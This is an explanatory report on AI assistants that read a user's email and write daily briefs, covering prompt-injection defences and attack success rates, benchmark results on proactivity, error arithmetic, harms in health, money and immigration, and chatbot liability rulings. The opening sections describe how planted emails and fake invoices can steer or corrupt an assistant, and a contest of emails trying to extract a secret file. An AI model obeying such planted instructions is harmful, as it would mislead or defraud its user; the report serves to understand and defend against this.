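Classifiers scan text from outside sources for signs of an attack as the model receives it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser in November 2025, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, which included better classifiers. Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier with a system that checks whether the agent is still doing its task, cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark. VentureBeat cautions that this result measures the guardrails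 and not a finished product.

Other defences separate trusted from untrusted text. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate outside text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The model still has to respect that separation. Microsoft's FIDES goes further by controlling where information may flow, using fixed rules that, like GAAP's labels, don't depend on the model's judgment. Such rules can stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but they can't keep the stranger's claims out of the brief, because the brief summarises what other people have written.

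An assistant could also read each message separately, extract only a date, an amount and a sender, and compare those. It could still find Ana's clash on Tuesday, and such short fields leave little room for an instruction. But it would still extract a false amount and date from the fake invoice.

Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends an email limits the damage when other defences fail. Since August 2026, users have been able to let Claude send Gmail messages without asking for confirmation (OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026)). Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* advises people to keep confirmation on. This is sound advice for most users, since a forwarded password reset is hard to take back.

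### How often attacks still succeed

Recent models resist these attacks much better than models did a year ago. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for the three versions of GPT-5.6. VentureBeat covers the older Opus 4.6, whose results depend heavily on the number of attempts.

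| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |
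| GPT-5.6 | Instructions typed directly by a user | About 0.05% (Sol version) |
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other content | 2.94% to 3.77% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies from this table. Anthropic says that no rigorous standard exists for comparing how well agents resist prompt injection. OpenAI's figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs Dots.

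The last row matters most for a mail assistant because email is one of the routes it covers and its rate is about 60 to 75 times the rate for direct attacks. TechRepublic notes that these are success rates in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a real breach. But sending email costs almost nothing. If a scam worked on 3% of the assistants that read it, a fraudster who reached 10,000 of them would mislead 300.

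The most encouraging evidence comes from a public contest described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file, and he now worries less about prompt injection. However, he had told it not to reply to emails, and after about 500 of them it noted that it was probably in a security exercise. A fraudster would instead send Ana one plausible invoice among her ordinary mail. The contest also tested only whether data got out, not how often a false claim would have reached a brief.

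PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on realistic office tasks, suggests the opposite. Its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, just as the model makers have one in reporting progress.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic says that even its combined safeguards are "not a guarantee". Engadget quotes Willison as saying that "we still don't know how to 100% reliably prevent this from happening". In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) named OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as the software he considers most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986.

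The newer results weaken Willison's argument about data theft and unwanted actions, because a model that rarely obeys instructions planted in messages, and is restricted by rules that block most of the harm, is much safer than the assistants of 2025. They do little to weaken the argument about corrupted advice, since a false invoice can distort that advice without the model disobeying anyone.

When Anthropic released a browser agent in August 2025, Willison also objected that end users can't reasonably be expected to make good decisions about these risks. Ana can't see hidden text, and she can't tell which morning's brief a stranger has influenced. The companies are better placed to protect her. For example, they could have the assistant show the sender's full address beside every request for money, and refuse to prepare a payment to anyone she has never paid until she confirms the details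 by phone.

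## How the daily list is made and where it goes wrong

A brief can mislead Ana even when nobody has sent her a deceptive message. The assistant may overlook a message, misread it or rank it too low. In each case, she sees only a brief with a wrong or missing line, but it matters which step failed because fixing one step does little for the others.

### One morning, step by step

Ten years of mail is too much to give a model every morning, so the assistant fetches what has arrived since its last check, or searches for likely words such as "due" and "appointment". The model receives only those results. Tax offices often email a notice that a new document is available on their website instead of the letter itself. If Ana's letter came that way, or as a scanned attachment that the software doesn't open, the model never receives the 30-day limit, and even a more capable model would miss it.

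The next risk is that the model misreads a message. The hospital's message moves the scan from Thursday to Tuesday, so a model filling in a single "date" field has to choose between two days. Current models would rarely get such a plain message wrong. A long thread in which the clinic offers three slots, withdraws one and confirms another in passing is harder. A subtler mistake would be to record the insurer's warning as "insurance payment due", because Ana may then look for a bill when she needs to enter a new card.

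An assistant can also miscalculate deadlines. If it counts the tax office's 30 days from this morning, it sets Ana's deadline three weeks too late, but the period doesn't always start on the letter's date either. German law, for example, presumes that a tax notice posted within the country arrives four days after posting, and the time to object runs from then. It is safest for the assistant to use the earliest plausible deadline and show the calculation, as in "Reply by Wednesday of next week, counting from the letter's date." Ana can check that against the letter, which she can't do with "Reply to tax office soon".

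Sometimes two sources disagree. Ana's calendar has the scan on Thursday and her email has it on Tuesday, so an assistant that always trusts the calendar gets it wrong. Trusting the newest source works here, but it would fail if the hospital's reminder system, still using the old booking, sent "See you on Thursday" an hour after the change. A person would realize that the first message announces a change and the second only repeats the old booking. An assistant that can't distinguish them should list both days and suggest that Ana phone the hospital.

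Ranking tends to favour items that sound urgent over more serious ones, even when no sender means to deceive. Shops, schools and colleagues write "urgent" on things that aren't, while hospitals and tax offices tend to use dull subject lines.

A published scoring rule shows how the problem can get built in. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, describe ProAct, an experimental assistant that uses the idle time between conversations to prepare for what its user will probably need next. ProAct scores each predicted need from 0 to 100 on four things: its relevance to the user (r), how much the assistant still doesn't know about it (g), how much the work would add to what is already in memory (v), and timeliness (t). By default the four count equally:

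S = 0.25r + 0.25g + 0.25v + 0.25t

ProAct starts work on needs that score at least 60. In the paper's example, slides for the next day's project review get scores of 95, 80, 90 and 95, for an overall score of 90.

The formula has no term for the harm of doing nothing. ProAct uses the score to decide what to prepare, not to order a brief, but suppose Ana's assistant ranked her mail this way. With invented scores, her colleague's meeting (80, 60, 70 and 95) gets 76, while the tax letter (90, 50, 50 and 30) gets 55 and stays off the list. The letter would reach 60 only when its timeliness score rose to 50, and by then several of her nine days might be gone.

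In the last step, the assistant writes the list, and an accurate summary can still leave out a condition the user needs to know. Suppose the hospital also tells Ana to eat nothing for six hours before the scan. If the assistant writes only "Scan moved to tomorrow, 10 a.m.", the entry is correct, but she eats breakfast and the hospital sends her home.

Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025 after bad summaries, then brought them back that September with iOS 26. Users now had to choose the news category themselves, and a notice warned them that summarizing could change a headline's meaning. Someone who doubts a headline can tap it and read the article, but Ana has no reason to doubt a line about a scan that really is tomorrow at 10.

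Anthropic's sample conversation for Claude Duet includes a reassurance that may be wrong. The assistant has asked the county to inspect a new café on 6 or 7 November. It then tells the owner that the espresso machine's installation has slipped to the 10th, four days before opening, and adds, "Tight, but it works." Health departments often want equipment in place before they pass a new café, so the schedule may not work. The example is an advertisement, and the café is presumably invented, but an owner who read that line would have little reason to check further. The same assistant sorts a 41-item opening checklist into 33 items that are done or on track, seven that it is watching and one that needs the owner today, so the owner depends on it having sorted the other 40 correctly.

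Small error rates compound across these steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the six steps (fetching, extracting, dating, settling conflicts, ranking and writing) handles an item correctly 98% of the time, and that errors are independent. All six steps would then go right for 89% of items, and on a morning with four important items, all four would be handled correctly 62% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and a good model may correct a date it misread earlier when it ranks the items, so the true figure could well be higher.

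### Advice that was right at five in the morning

A brief can be out of date by the time Ana reads it. If the hospital moves the scan again at 9 a.m., a brief made once each morning, like Google's, still has the old time. The word "tomorrow" is also wrong if she opens Monday's brief on Tuesday, so a calendar date is safer. The assistant also has no information about what happens outside the accounts it reads. If Ana gives the insurer her new card number by phone, the next brief may still warn her about the insurance.

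More frequent checks shorten the delay but cost more to run. Claude Duet's checks already use part of the allowance for ordinary conversations with Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026).

If a hypothetical assistant checked email every four hours, a message would wait two hours on average and four at worst. That delay would be fine for a tax letter but could be a problem for the job candidate in Anthropic's sample brief, whose other offer expires at 6 p.m. If she wrote at 2:15 p.m. that she now needed an answer by 5, an assistant that checked at 2 and 6 would read her message an hour too late.

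ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks avoid most of this delay because they can start when a message arrives in Gmail or Slack. In TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'*, Eric Hal Schwartz describes setting one up in September 2026 to watch everything that reached his inbox. ChatGPT could interrupt him only when a message created an actual obligation, and then it had to suggest a response and have a draft ready.

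How well a rule like this works depends heavily on its wording. It would rightly keep the friend's pregnancy out of Ana's alerts. But the insurer's email only announces that her cover will end, which doesn't strictly create an obligation, so an assistant that applies the rule literally might leave it out. A task that runs whenever a new message arrives also has to check each new appointment against the others, or it won't find the clash on Tuesday.

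ChatGPT Pulse removed suggestions after a day unless the user saved them. This kept people from acting on last week's suggestions, but it also meant that someone who missed a deadline couldn't look back to check whether Pulse had included it.

### What users leave unsaid

Figures on the accuracy of real briefs are scarce, so the best evidence on how often assistants catch things nobody points out comes from simulations. *π-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and nine other Chinese institutions, simulates a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier, each with a sequence of 20 tasks that share files and a history.

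Each task opens with a short request, or sometimes an automatic signal, that leaves out part of what the user wants, such as a file-naming convention the user and the assistant agreed on in an earlier session. The 100 tasks contain 524 of these hidden needs. GPT-5.4 plays the user and checks after each reply whether the assistant has met a hidden need without prompting or asked a question aimed directly at one. "Anything else?" doesn't count. If the assistant has done neither, the simulated user states one of the needs and the task continues.

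The proactivity score is the share of hidden needs that the assistant met or asked about. The completeness score is the share of checklist items that its work satisfied. Nine models each ran every task three times. GPT-5.4 had the best proactivity, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best completeness, at 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 reached 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so it did fairly well once someone told it what was missing.

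Depending on the model, the simulated user had to state between 26% and 47% of the hidden needs, and the completeness scores benefit from that help. An assistant writing a morning brief gets no such help, because a user like Ana reads the brief only after it is finished.

The most relevant results for a daily brief come from one kind of legal work, preparing a matter for handover to somebody else. On this task, the models averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could usually draft the document, but they often missed absent materials, obstacles to progress and necessary follow-ups, which make up much of a daily brief.

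The models also seldom asked questions. They uncovered only 8% to 12% of the hidden needs by asking a pointed question, and this share varied little between strong and weak models. Otherwise, they either acted on a need or waited for the user to mention it.

Memory of earlier sessions helped the models. The researchers removed those sessions from groups of linked tasks and ran only the last task in each group. For the three models they tested this way, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points and completeness by 2.5. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 78.5% to 64.9%. An assistant that forgets Ana's business every night will therefore probably write a worse brief. This is the main argument for keeping notes, even though they make her privacy harder to protect.

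GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, but it also served as the simulated user and one of the graders, which could favour it. The researchers had three human experts check the grading. The experts disagreed with only 2.7% of the checklist judgments and 1.5% of the judgments about hidden needs, so careless grading doesn't explain the low scores.

### A simulated phone

A typical π-Bench user asks for something, even if only vaguely. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an assistant that has to speak first. The researchers, some of them at Apple, simulated a phone with apps such as email, calendar, messages and shopping. A language model plays the user and has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would. The assistant watches what the user does and reads incoming messages in full, while the user sees only a short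 preview.

While it watches, the assistant can read but can't change anything. When it finds something that might be useful, it proposes a plan and waits for a response. For example, if a roommate texts that they are out of soap while the user's shopping list is half finished, it might offer to add soap. The simulated user has instructions to reject vague or mistaken proposals. If the user accepts, the assistant carries out the plan. It succeeds if the user's goal has been met by the end.

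The researchers ran seven models four times on each of 143 scenarios.

| Model | Average success | Succeeded at least once in four runs | Succeeded in all four runs | Proposals the user accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 60.8% | 18.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 57.3% | 17.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
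| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 17.6% |

The bottom three models are small enough to run on a phone. Nathani and colleagues argue that assistants that watch people constantly should run there to protect privacy, but their own results show how much accuracy is lost. Qwen's proposals were nearly as welcome as Gemini 3 Flash's, but it succeeded less than half as often, so it often identified what the user needed and then failed to do it. That weakness matters less for a brief that only lists things. The researchers suggest having a small model on the phone watch and a large one in the cloud act once the user agrees, though they haven't tested the combination.

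Some proposals failed because they came too early. The simulated user ignored about 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of Gemma's and looked for more information instead, for instance by opening the email the proposal was based on. A brief has the same problem every morning because it tells Ana about messages she hasn't read.

The models that read more items also tended to do better. The four large ones read about 20 items per scenario before and between proposals, and Gemma read about nine. Real inboxes are full of irrelevant notifications. When the researchers added up to six of these a minute, Claude's success rate held steady, but GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's fell noticeably.

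### Right once and right every time

The gap between the two middle columns of the table is more informative about daily use than the average is. Claude succeeded at least once in four runs on 61% of the scenarios and in all four on 18%. It therefore failed 39% of the scenarios every time and got 43% right on some runs but not others. If it had the same 42% chance of success in every scenario, it would have succeeded at least once on 89% and in all four runs on only 3%, so Claude was more dependable on some scenarios than on others.

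Once Ana knew that her assistant always missed a certain kind of message, she could learn to work around it. Inconsistent performance is harder to work around. If the assistant catches an expiring card in March, she will reasonably stop watching for the next one, which it may miss in June.

### Working ahead

An assistant that writes a brief overnight has to predict what the user will need in the morning. Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on this kind of prediction with 200 invented scenarios in 40 subject areas. Each scenario has a sheet of facts and a sequence of things the user will want to know, some of which follow from others. In one, a young analyst learns that her employer matches contributions to a retirement account, and will then probably ask how to enrol.

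ProAct needed an average of 6.9 turns to cover everything essential, down from 8.1 when the same assistant waited for questions. The share of its claims that had no support in the fact sheet fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. The benefit came from predicting what the user would need and preparing for it. A version that used its idle time without first making that prediction saved less than 1% of turns, although it processed about 70,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per scenario.

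ProAct anticipated 703 of the 1,572 needs (45%) that the scenarios' designers had marked as predictable. An earlier design, adapted for comparison, anticipated 32. Allowing more searches raised ProAct's share, but past a certain point it barely reduced the number of questions the user had to ask. Hu and colleagues describe their results as controlled evidence, not a guarantee of how an assistant would perform in the open world. They also warn that preparation can backfire when the assistant pushes material of little value.

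An assistant that foresees 45% of what Ana will need would save her real effort. But ProAct missed more than half of the needs in its test scenarios, which were built to include needs that someone had judged foreseeable.

### How far a simulated inbox resembles a real one

The models in these tests are already old. The simulated phone test used models from 2025 and earlier, and most of the models in π-Bench date from early 2026. Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, and Dots run on GPT-6 Astra. Success rates of 42% or 67% are therefore probably too low for current assistants, perhaps by a wide margin. The finding that assistants complete work better than they notice what is missing seems more likely to hold for newer models.

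Better models don't make the simulations more realistic, though, and a real mailbox is harder in some ways. ProAct's sample fact sheet has only 28 facts, all available to the assistant, so the test barely measures whether an assistant can find one tax letter among tens of thousands of emails. The simulated phone runs for at most ten turns, and its makers acknowledge that the scenarios may not cover tasks that stretch over several days, as Ana's tax letter does.

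Help is also needed more often in the simulations than in real life, because their designers built each scenario around something for the assistant to do. On many real mornings, little needs doing and the brief should be very short. The simulations can't show how often an assistant would invent a need on those days.

Simulated users also vary less than real people. Nathani and colleagues point out that their simulated users don't get tired or emotional, and don't differ in how much they trust the assistant. Some real users would accept a proposal without reading the message behind it, while others would reject a good one because it came at a bad moment. However, the tests may underestimate real assistants in one respect, because a real assistant can learn from months of a user's corrections.

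### A year of mail in numbers

Most mail doesn't matter, so even an accurate assistant can produce a list that is mostly wrong. The following figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any inbox where important messages are rare.

Suppose Ana receives 60 messages a day and 1 in 100 is important. That makes 21,900 messages a year, of which 219 are important. An assistant with 98% recall finds about 215 of them and misses about four. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 21,681 messages, it raises about 1,084 false alarms. It then flags about 1,300 messages in all, of which only about one in six is important.

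Keeping recall at 98% and changing only the share of unimportant messages that the assistant flags gives these results:

| Unimportant messages flagged | False alarms a year | Flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,084 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 1% | 217 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 0.6 | 91% |

An assistant that correctly ignores 95% of unimportant mail is still wrong about most of the messages it flags. It has to ignore 99% before half of its flags are right. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more important mail, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

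A fixed length makes this worse. A brief with five entries every morning has 1,825 entries a year. If only 219 messages were important, at least 88% of those entries would be about something else, however good the model was. An assistant that can send a one-line brief, or none, avoids this, but paying users may wonder on those days whether it is working.

A user who tries an assistant for a month and notices no mistakes has learned fairly little about how often it misses important messages. Ana gets about 18 important messages a month. If each is equally likely to be missed, an assistant with 98% recall has a 70% chance of missing none that month. An assistant with 95% recall, which would miss about 11 important messages a year, still has a 40% chance.

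TechRadar's afternoon-long experiment was a good way to find out whether it feels pleasant to stop checking email, but it was far too short to test whether the assistant misses important messages. If 20 messages arrive in an afternoon and 1 in 100 matters, there is only an 18% chance that any of them matters.

Old mail would make a much better test. Ana already knows which of last year's messages mattered, because she remembers the fine, the missed appointment and the refund she claimed. An assistant could write briefs for 100 mornings from that year, and she could count how many of the important messages appeared. The software would have to hide everything that arrived after each morning from the assistant, or later reminders would reveal which messages mattered.

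## What a mistake costs and who pays

A late reply to a colleague and a lapsed insurance policy each count as one miss in an assistant's error rate. Ana can make up for the late reply with an apology, but a new policy bought on Wednesday won't cover a crash she had on Tuesday.

### Mistakes people can undo

The next morning's brief can limit the damage from a bad one. If Monday's brief omits the tax letter, Ana still has nine days in which a later one might include it. Her insurance, however, lapses at midnight, before the next brief arrives. The harm from a miss therefore depends on the time left as well as the sum involved. Nine more briefs are also less likely to catch the letter than nine independent checks would be, because an assistant that misread it on Monday may well misread it the same way on Tuesday.

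Many mistakes are only partly reversible. The hospital can rebook a missed scan, but the scan will still happen weeks late. Some legal systems allow expired deadlines to be reopened. German tax law, for example, lets people who missed a deadline through no fault of their own ask to have it reopened, normally within a month after the obstacle ends. Ana would have trouble arguing that she was not at fault for trusting an app when the letter was in her mailbox.

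False alarms usually waste a minute of the user's time. They do more harm when the user or the assistant acts on them, for instance by paying a fake invoice. A bank can often reverse a card payment, but a bank transfer is much harder to recover.

### Health

Suppose the assistant still lists Ana's scan for Thursday, so she misses it on Tuesday. She loses some time if the scan would have found nothing, but the delay could matter a great deal if it would have found a tumour. In a 2020 BMJ paper, Hanna and colleagues combined 34 studies of delayed cancer treatment and found that each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. The studies were observational. Because most scans don't lead to surgery, the figure applies to the bad case rather than the average missed appointment.

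Here the assistant only had to tell Ana about a message: "The hospital has moved your scan to Tuesday at 10." Advice goes further, for example "Your last results were normal, so you could postpone this." Ana can check the first statement by opening the email, but she would need a doctor to check the second.

Bean and colleagues tested how well AI medical advice works for ordinary people in a randomized study of about 1,300 people in the UK, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. When given written medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models to work through the scenarios named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever method they liked. Users often left out important details, and the models' answers mixed good and bad suggestions.

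The study used models from 2024, and newer ones have better medical knowledge and generate better questions. A proactive assistant also already has the hospital's letters, which the study's chatbots did not. But it has no record of the symptom that Ana never mentioned in an email, and because she didn't start the conversation, she may not think to mention it.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pending lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. No court has tested these claims.

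### Money

Ana's insurer has sent two emails, a renewal notice last month and a warning today that her card has expired. An assistant that relies on the older email might write "Car insurance renews tonight", and she would assume she'll still be covered. In the UK, the fixed penalty for driving uninsured is £300 and six penalty points. If she injures somebody, she may have to pay the compensation herself, which could exceed the value of everything she owns.

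The fake invoice costs more on average, at least for businesses. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email fraud, with losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. A private person like Ana would normally lose far less.

When an assistant goes from telling a user "Your insurer couldn't charge your card" to telling her "Let this policy lapse and take this cheaper one," it has gone from pointing to a message to giving advice, which could be bad if the new policy excludes something she needs.

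In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law and consumer rights. The tools scored between 55% and 71%. One question deliberately misstated the annual limit for a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected it. Current models would probably do better, but this kind of error matters for a daily brief because people often state rules confidently and wrongly in emails. An assistant could repeat a colleague's wrong figure for a tax allowance as financial guidance.

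### Law and immigration

Daniel, another invented user, is waiting for a hearing in a US immigration court. His lawyer emails him that the court has moved it from June to March. If the assistant keeps the June date and Daniel misses the hearing, the judge can order his removal from the country. For the next ten years, he then can't apply for several of the main ways to stay legally, provided he had been told of the consequences of not appearing. He has 180 days to ask the court to reopen the case if exceptional circumstances kept him away, but the statute's examples include serious illness and a death in the family, so a wrong date in the assistant's daily brief would probably not qualify.

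The assistant could simply point Daniel to the email by writing, "Your hearing is now in March. See your lawyer's email." If it added that he had time to visit his mother abroad first, it would be giving immigration advice, and leaving the country can end some pending applications.

AI has done well on pure legal research. The testing company Vals AI reported in October 2025 that four AI products scored 74% to 78% on a set of US legal research questions, while lawyers scored 69%. About a year earlier, Stanford researchers had found that specialist legal tools invented or misdescribed law in 17% to 33% of their answers.

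Noticing what a legal matter needs seems to be harder. In *π-BENCH*, the test with simulated professionals, GPT-5.4 met or asked about 76% of the pharmacist's unstated needs and 78% of the financier's, but only 57% of the law trainee's. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 83%, 74% and 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also scored lowest on the law trainee among these three occupations. The tasks were office work, not advice to the public, and each occupation had only 20 of them, so the gap may reflect the particular tasks. Still, Daniel's assistant faced the same type of problem, because it had to recognize that the new date mattered when nobody had asked it about the hearing.

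### Compared with no assistant

People also miss things when they don't use an assistant. Whether an assistant reduces the number they miss depends on how many items it misses and how many of those the user catches anyway. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose 219 important items reach Ana in a year, as in the earlier calculation, and each one she misses costs her $300. Alone, she misses six, which costs $1,800. An assistant with 95% recall misses about 11. What she then loses depends on how much she still reads for herself:

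yearly cost = items × (1 − recall) × (1 − share of misses the user catches) × cost per miss

| Situation | Items missed in the end | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 6 | $1,800 |
| Assistant; Ana catches half of its misses | 5.5 | about $1,640 |
| Assistant; Ana catches a tenth of its misses | 9.9 | about $2,960 |
| Assistant; Ana catches none of its misses | 11 | about $3,290 |

The assistant saves her money only if she catches at least 45% of what it misses. If she catches half, she gains about $160 a year, which a $13-a-month subscription would cancel out. If she catches a tenth, she is about $1,160 worse off than with no assistant. The calculation leaves out the time she saves, which could easily be worth more than $160. But she saves that time largely by reading less mail, which makes her less likely to catch what the assistant misses.

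A better assistant needs less supervision. With recall above about 97.3%, Ana's own rate in this example, it would do better than she does even if she never checked. At 98% recall, it would miss 4.4 items and cost her about $1,310. But she could hardly tell from a month's trial whether her assistant is that good.

The flat $300 also leaves out the risk that should worry her most. Suppose one item in the year is worth $40,000 and the rest about $118 each, which keeps the average at $300. If she is equally likely to miss any item, her chance of missing the $40,000 one is 1 in 37 without an assistant and 1 in 22 with one she barely checks, a difference she wouldn't notice in most years.

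### What the terms of service leave to the user

If the assistant's mistake costs Ana money, the contract she accepted at sign-up is likely to be the first obstacle to getting it back. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, apply to consumers outside Europe. They offer the service "as is", exclude indirect and consequential losses, and cap OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For somebody who has paid $20 a month for the past year, the cap is $240, far less than the value of the right to stay in the US that Daniel lost.

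Users also agree to resolve disputes individually through private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating the account. They can still use small claims court. The caps apply only as far as local law permits, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.

The same contract requires users to check output for accuracy before they use it, and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. That is reasonable to ask of someone who requests an essay, but it works badly for a brief, because Ana can find its omissions only by reading all her mail. Google Labs likewise told users of CC, an early assistant that wrote morning briefs, always to consult a qualified professional for medical, legal or financial advice, but someone whose brief omitted the tax letter has no reason to call one.

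Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer it quotes, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". Most people understand this in the abstract, but a product that reads a lawyer's letters and tells the user what to do about them encourages the user to forget it.

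Business users take on more liability than individual users. Under OpenAI's terms, a business must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the business's use of the service. If a café owner's assistant promised a customer the wrong delivery date, the owner could have to compensate the customer and, if the customer also sued OpenAI, pay OpenAI's lawyers.

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). US rules give this position some support. They protect consumers from unauthorized transfers, but generally not from transfers by a person the customer gave the means of access to, until the customer tells the bank that person is no longer authorized. It is unsettled whether software counts as such a person.

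### From Air Canada to Munich

The best-known ruling on bad advice from a chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to give him the discount.

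The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show, and did, that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or chatbot, which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called "a remarkable submission". Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

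Ana would find this ruling harder to rely on than headlines about it suggest. Air Canada misstated its own policy, which it could have looked up, whereas an assistant reports what other people have written. The airline also tried to invoke its contract terms but never filed a copy of them, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. Moffatt could also point to a false statement. If Ana's brief omits the tax letter, her case is harder to win because she has to argue that a list headed "what matters today" implies that nothing else does, though that argument seems fair given how the companies advertise these products.

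A German court has since gone further, ordering a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from describing the two managing directors as specialists, a title neither held (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). According to the judgment, issued in Hamm on 12 May 2026 and hosted online by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic's website had never called the directors specialists, though it had advertised that some of its employed doctors were. The chatbot may have transferred the employees' titles to their bosses, much as an assistant might attach one email's date to another's appointment. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the clinic's defence that the chatbot was a third party, and describes the ruling as consistent with Moffatt's case.

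Sixteen days later, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had linked two publishers to subscription traps and other scams. The official text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), shows that one overview also included advice not to pay unjustified demands and to dispute any debt collection in writing at once. The publishers said the facts behind this advice concerned other companies.

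Search engines are normally liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains that the Munich court refused Google this protection because an overview composes new statements instead of listing links, and because people can use the internet without it. The court also rejected the argument that users can check the sources, because the overview reads as a complete answer. Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

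A brief is also a new text that software composes from other people's words, so the reasoning on authorship applies well to it. The remedies would help Ana less, because both German courts ordered a company to stop making false statements and neither awarded damages to a reader who had acted on them. She needs compensation, since an order to stop would come too late for her insurance.

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that this person or organization should answer for it (summarized in Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Under this principle, Air Canada is clearly responsible for its chatbot. With a personal assistant, the company that runs it and the user who switched it on could both be said to deploy it. If Ana's assistant accepts the Tuesday meeting or agrees to buy a sofa, the colleague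 and the shop will expect Ana to honor the commitment, and the principle would often support them.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives users in Europe a stronger claim, but only for a narrow set of losses. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and covers free products if a company supplies them commercially. ActuIA notes that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another company built the model.

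OpenAI released Dots in the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the cutoff. The old 1985 directive still applies to products that were already on the market at the cutoff. It is unclear how long that will help OpenAI, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, and AI companies change their models every few months.

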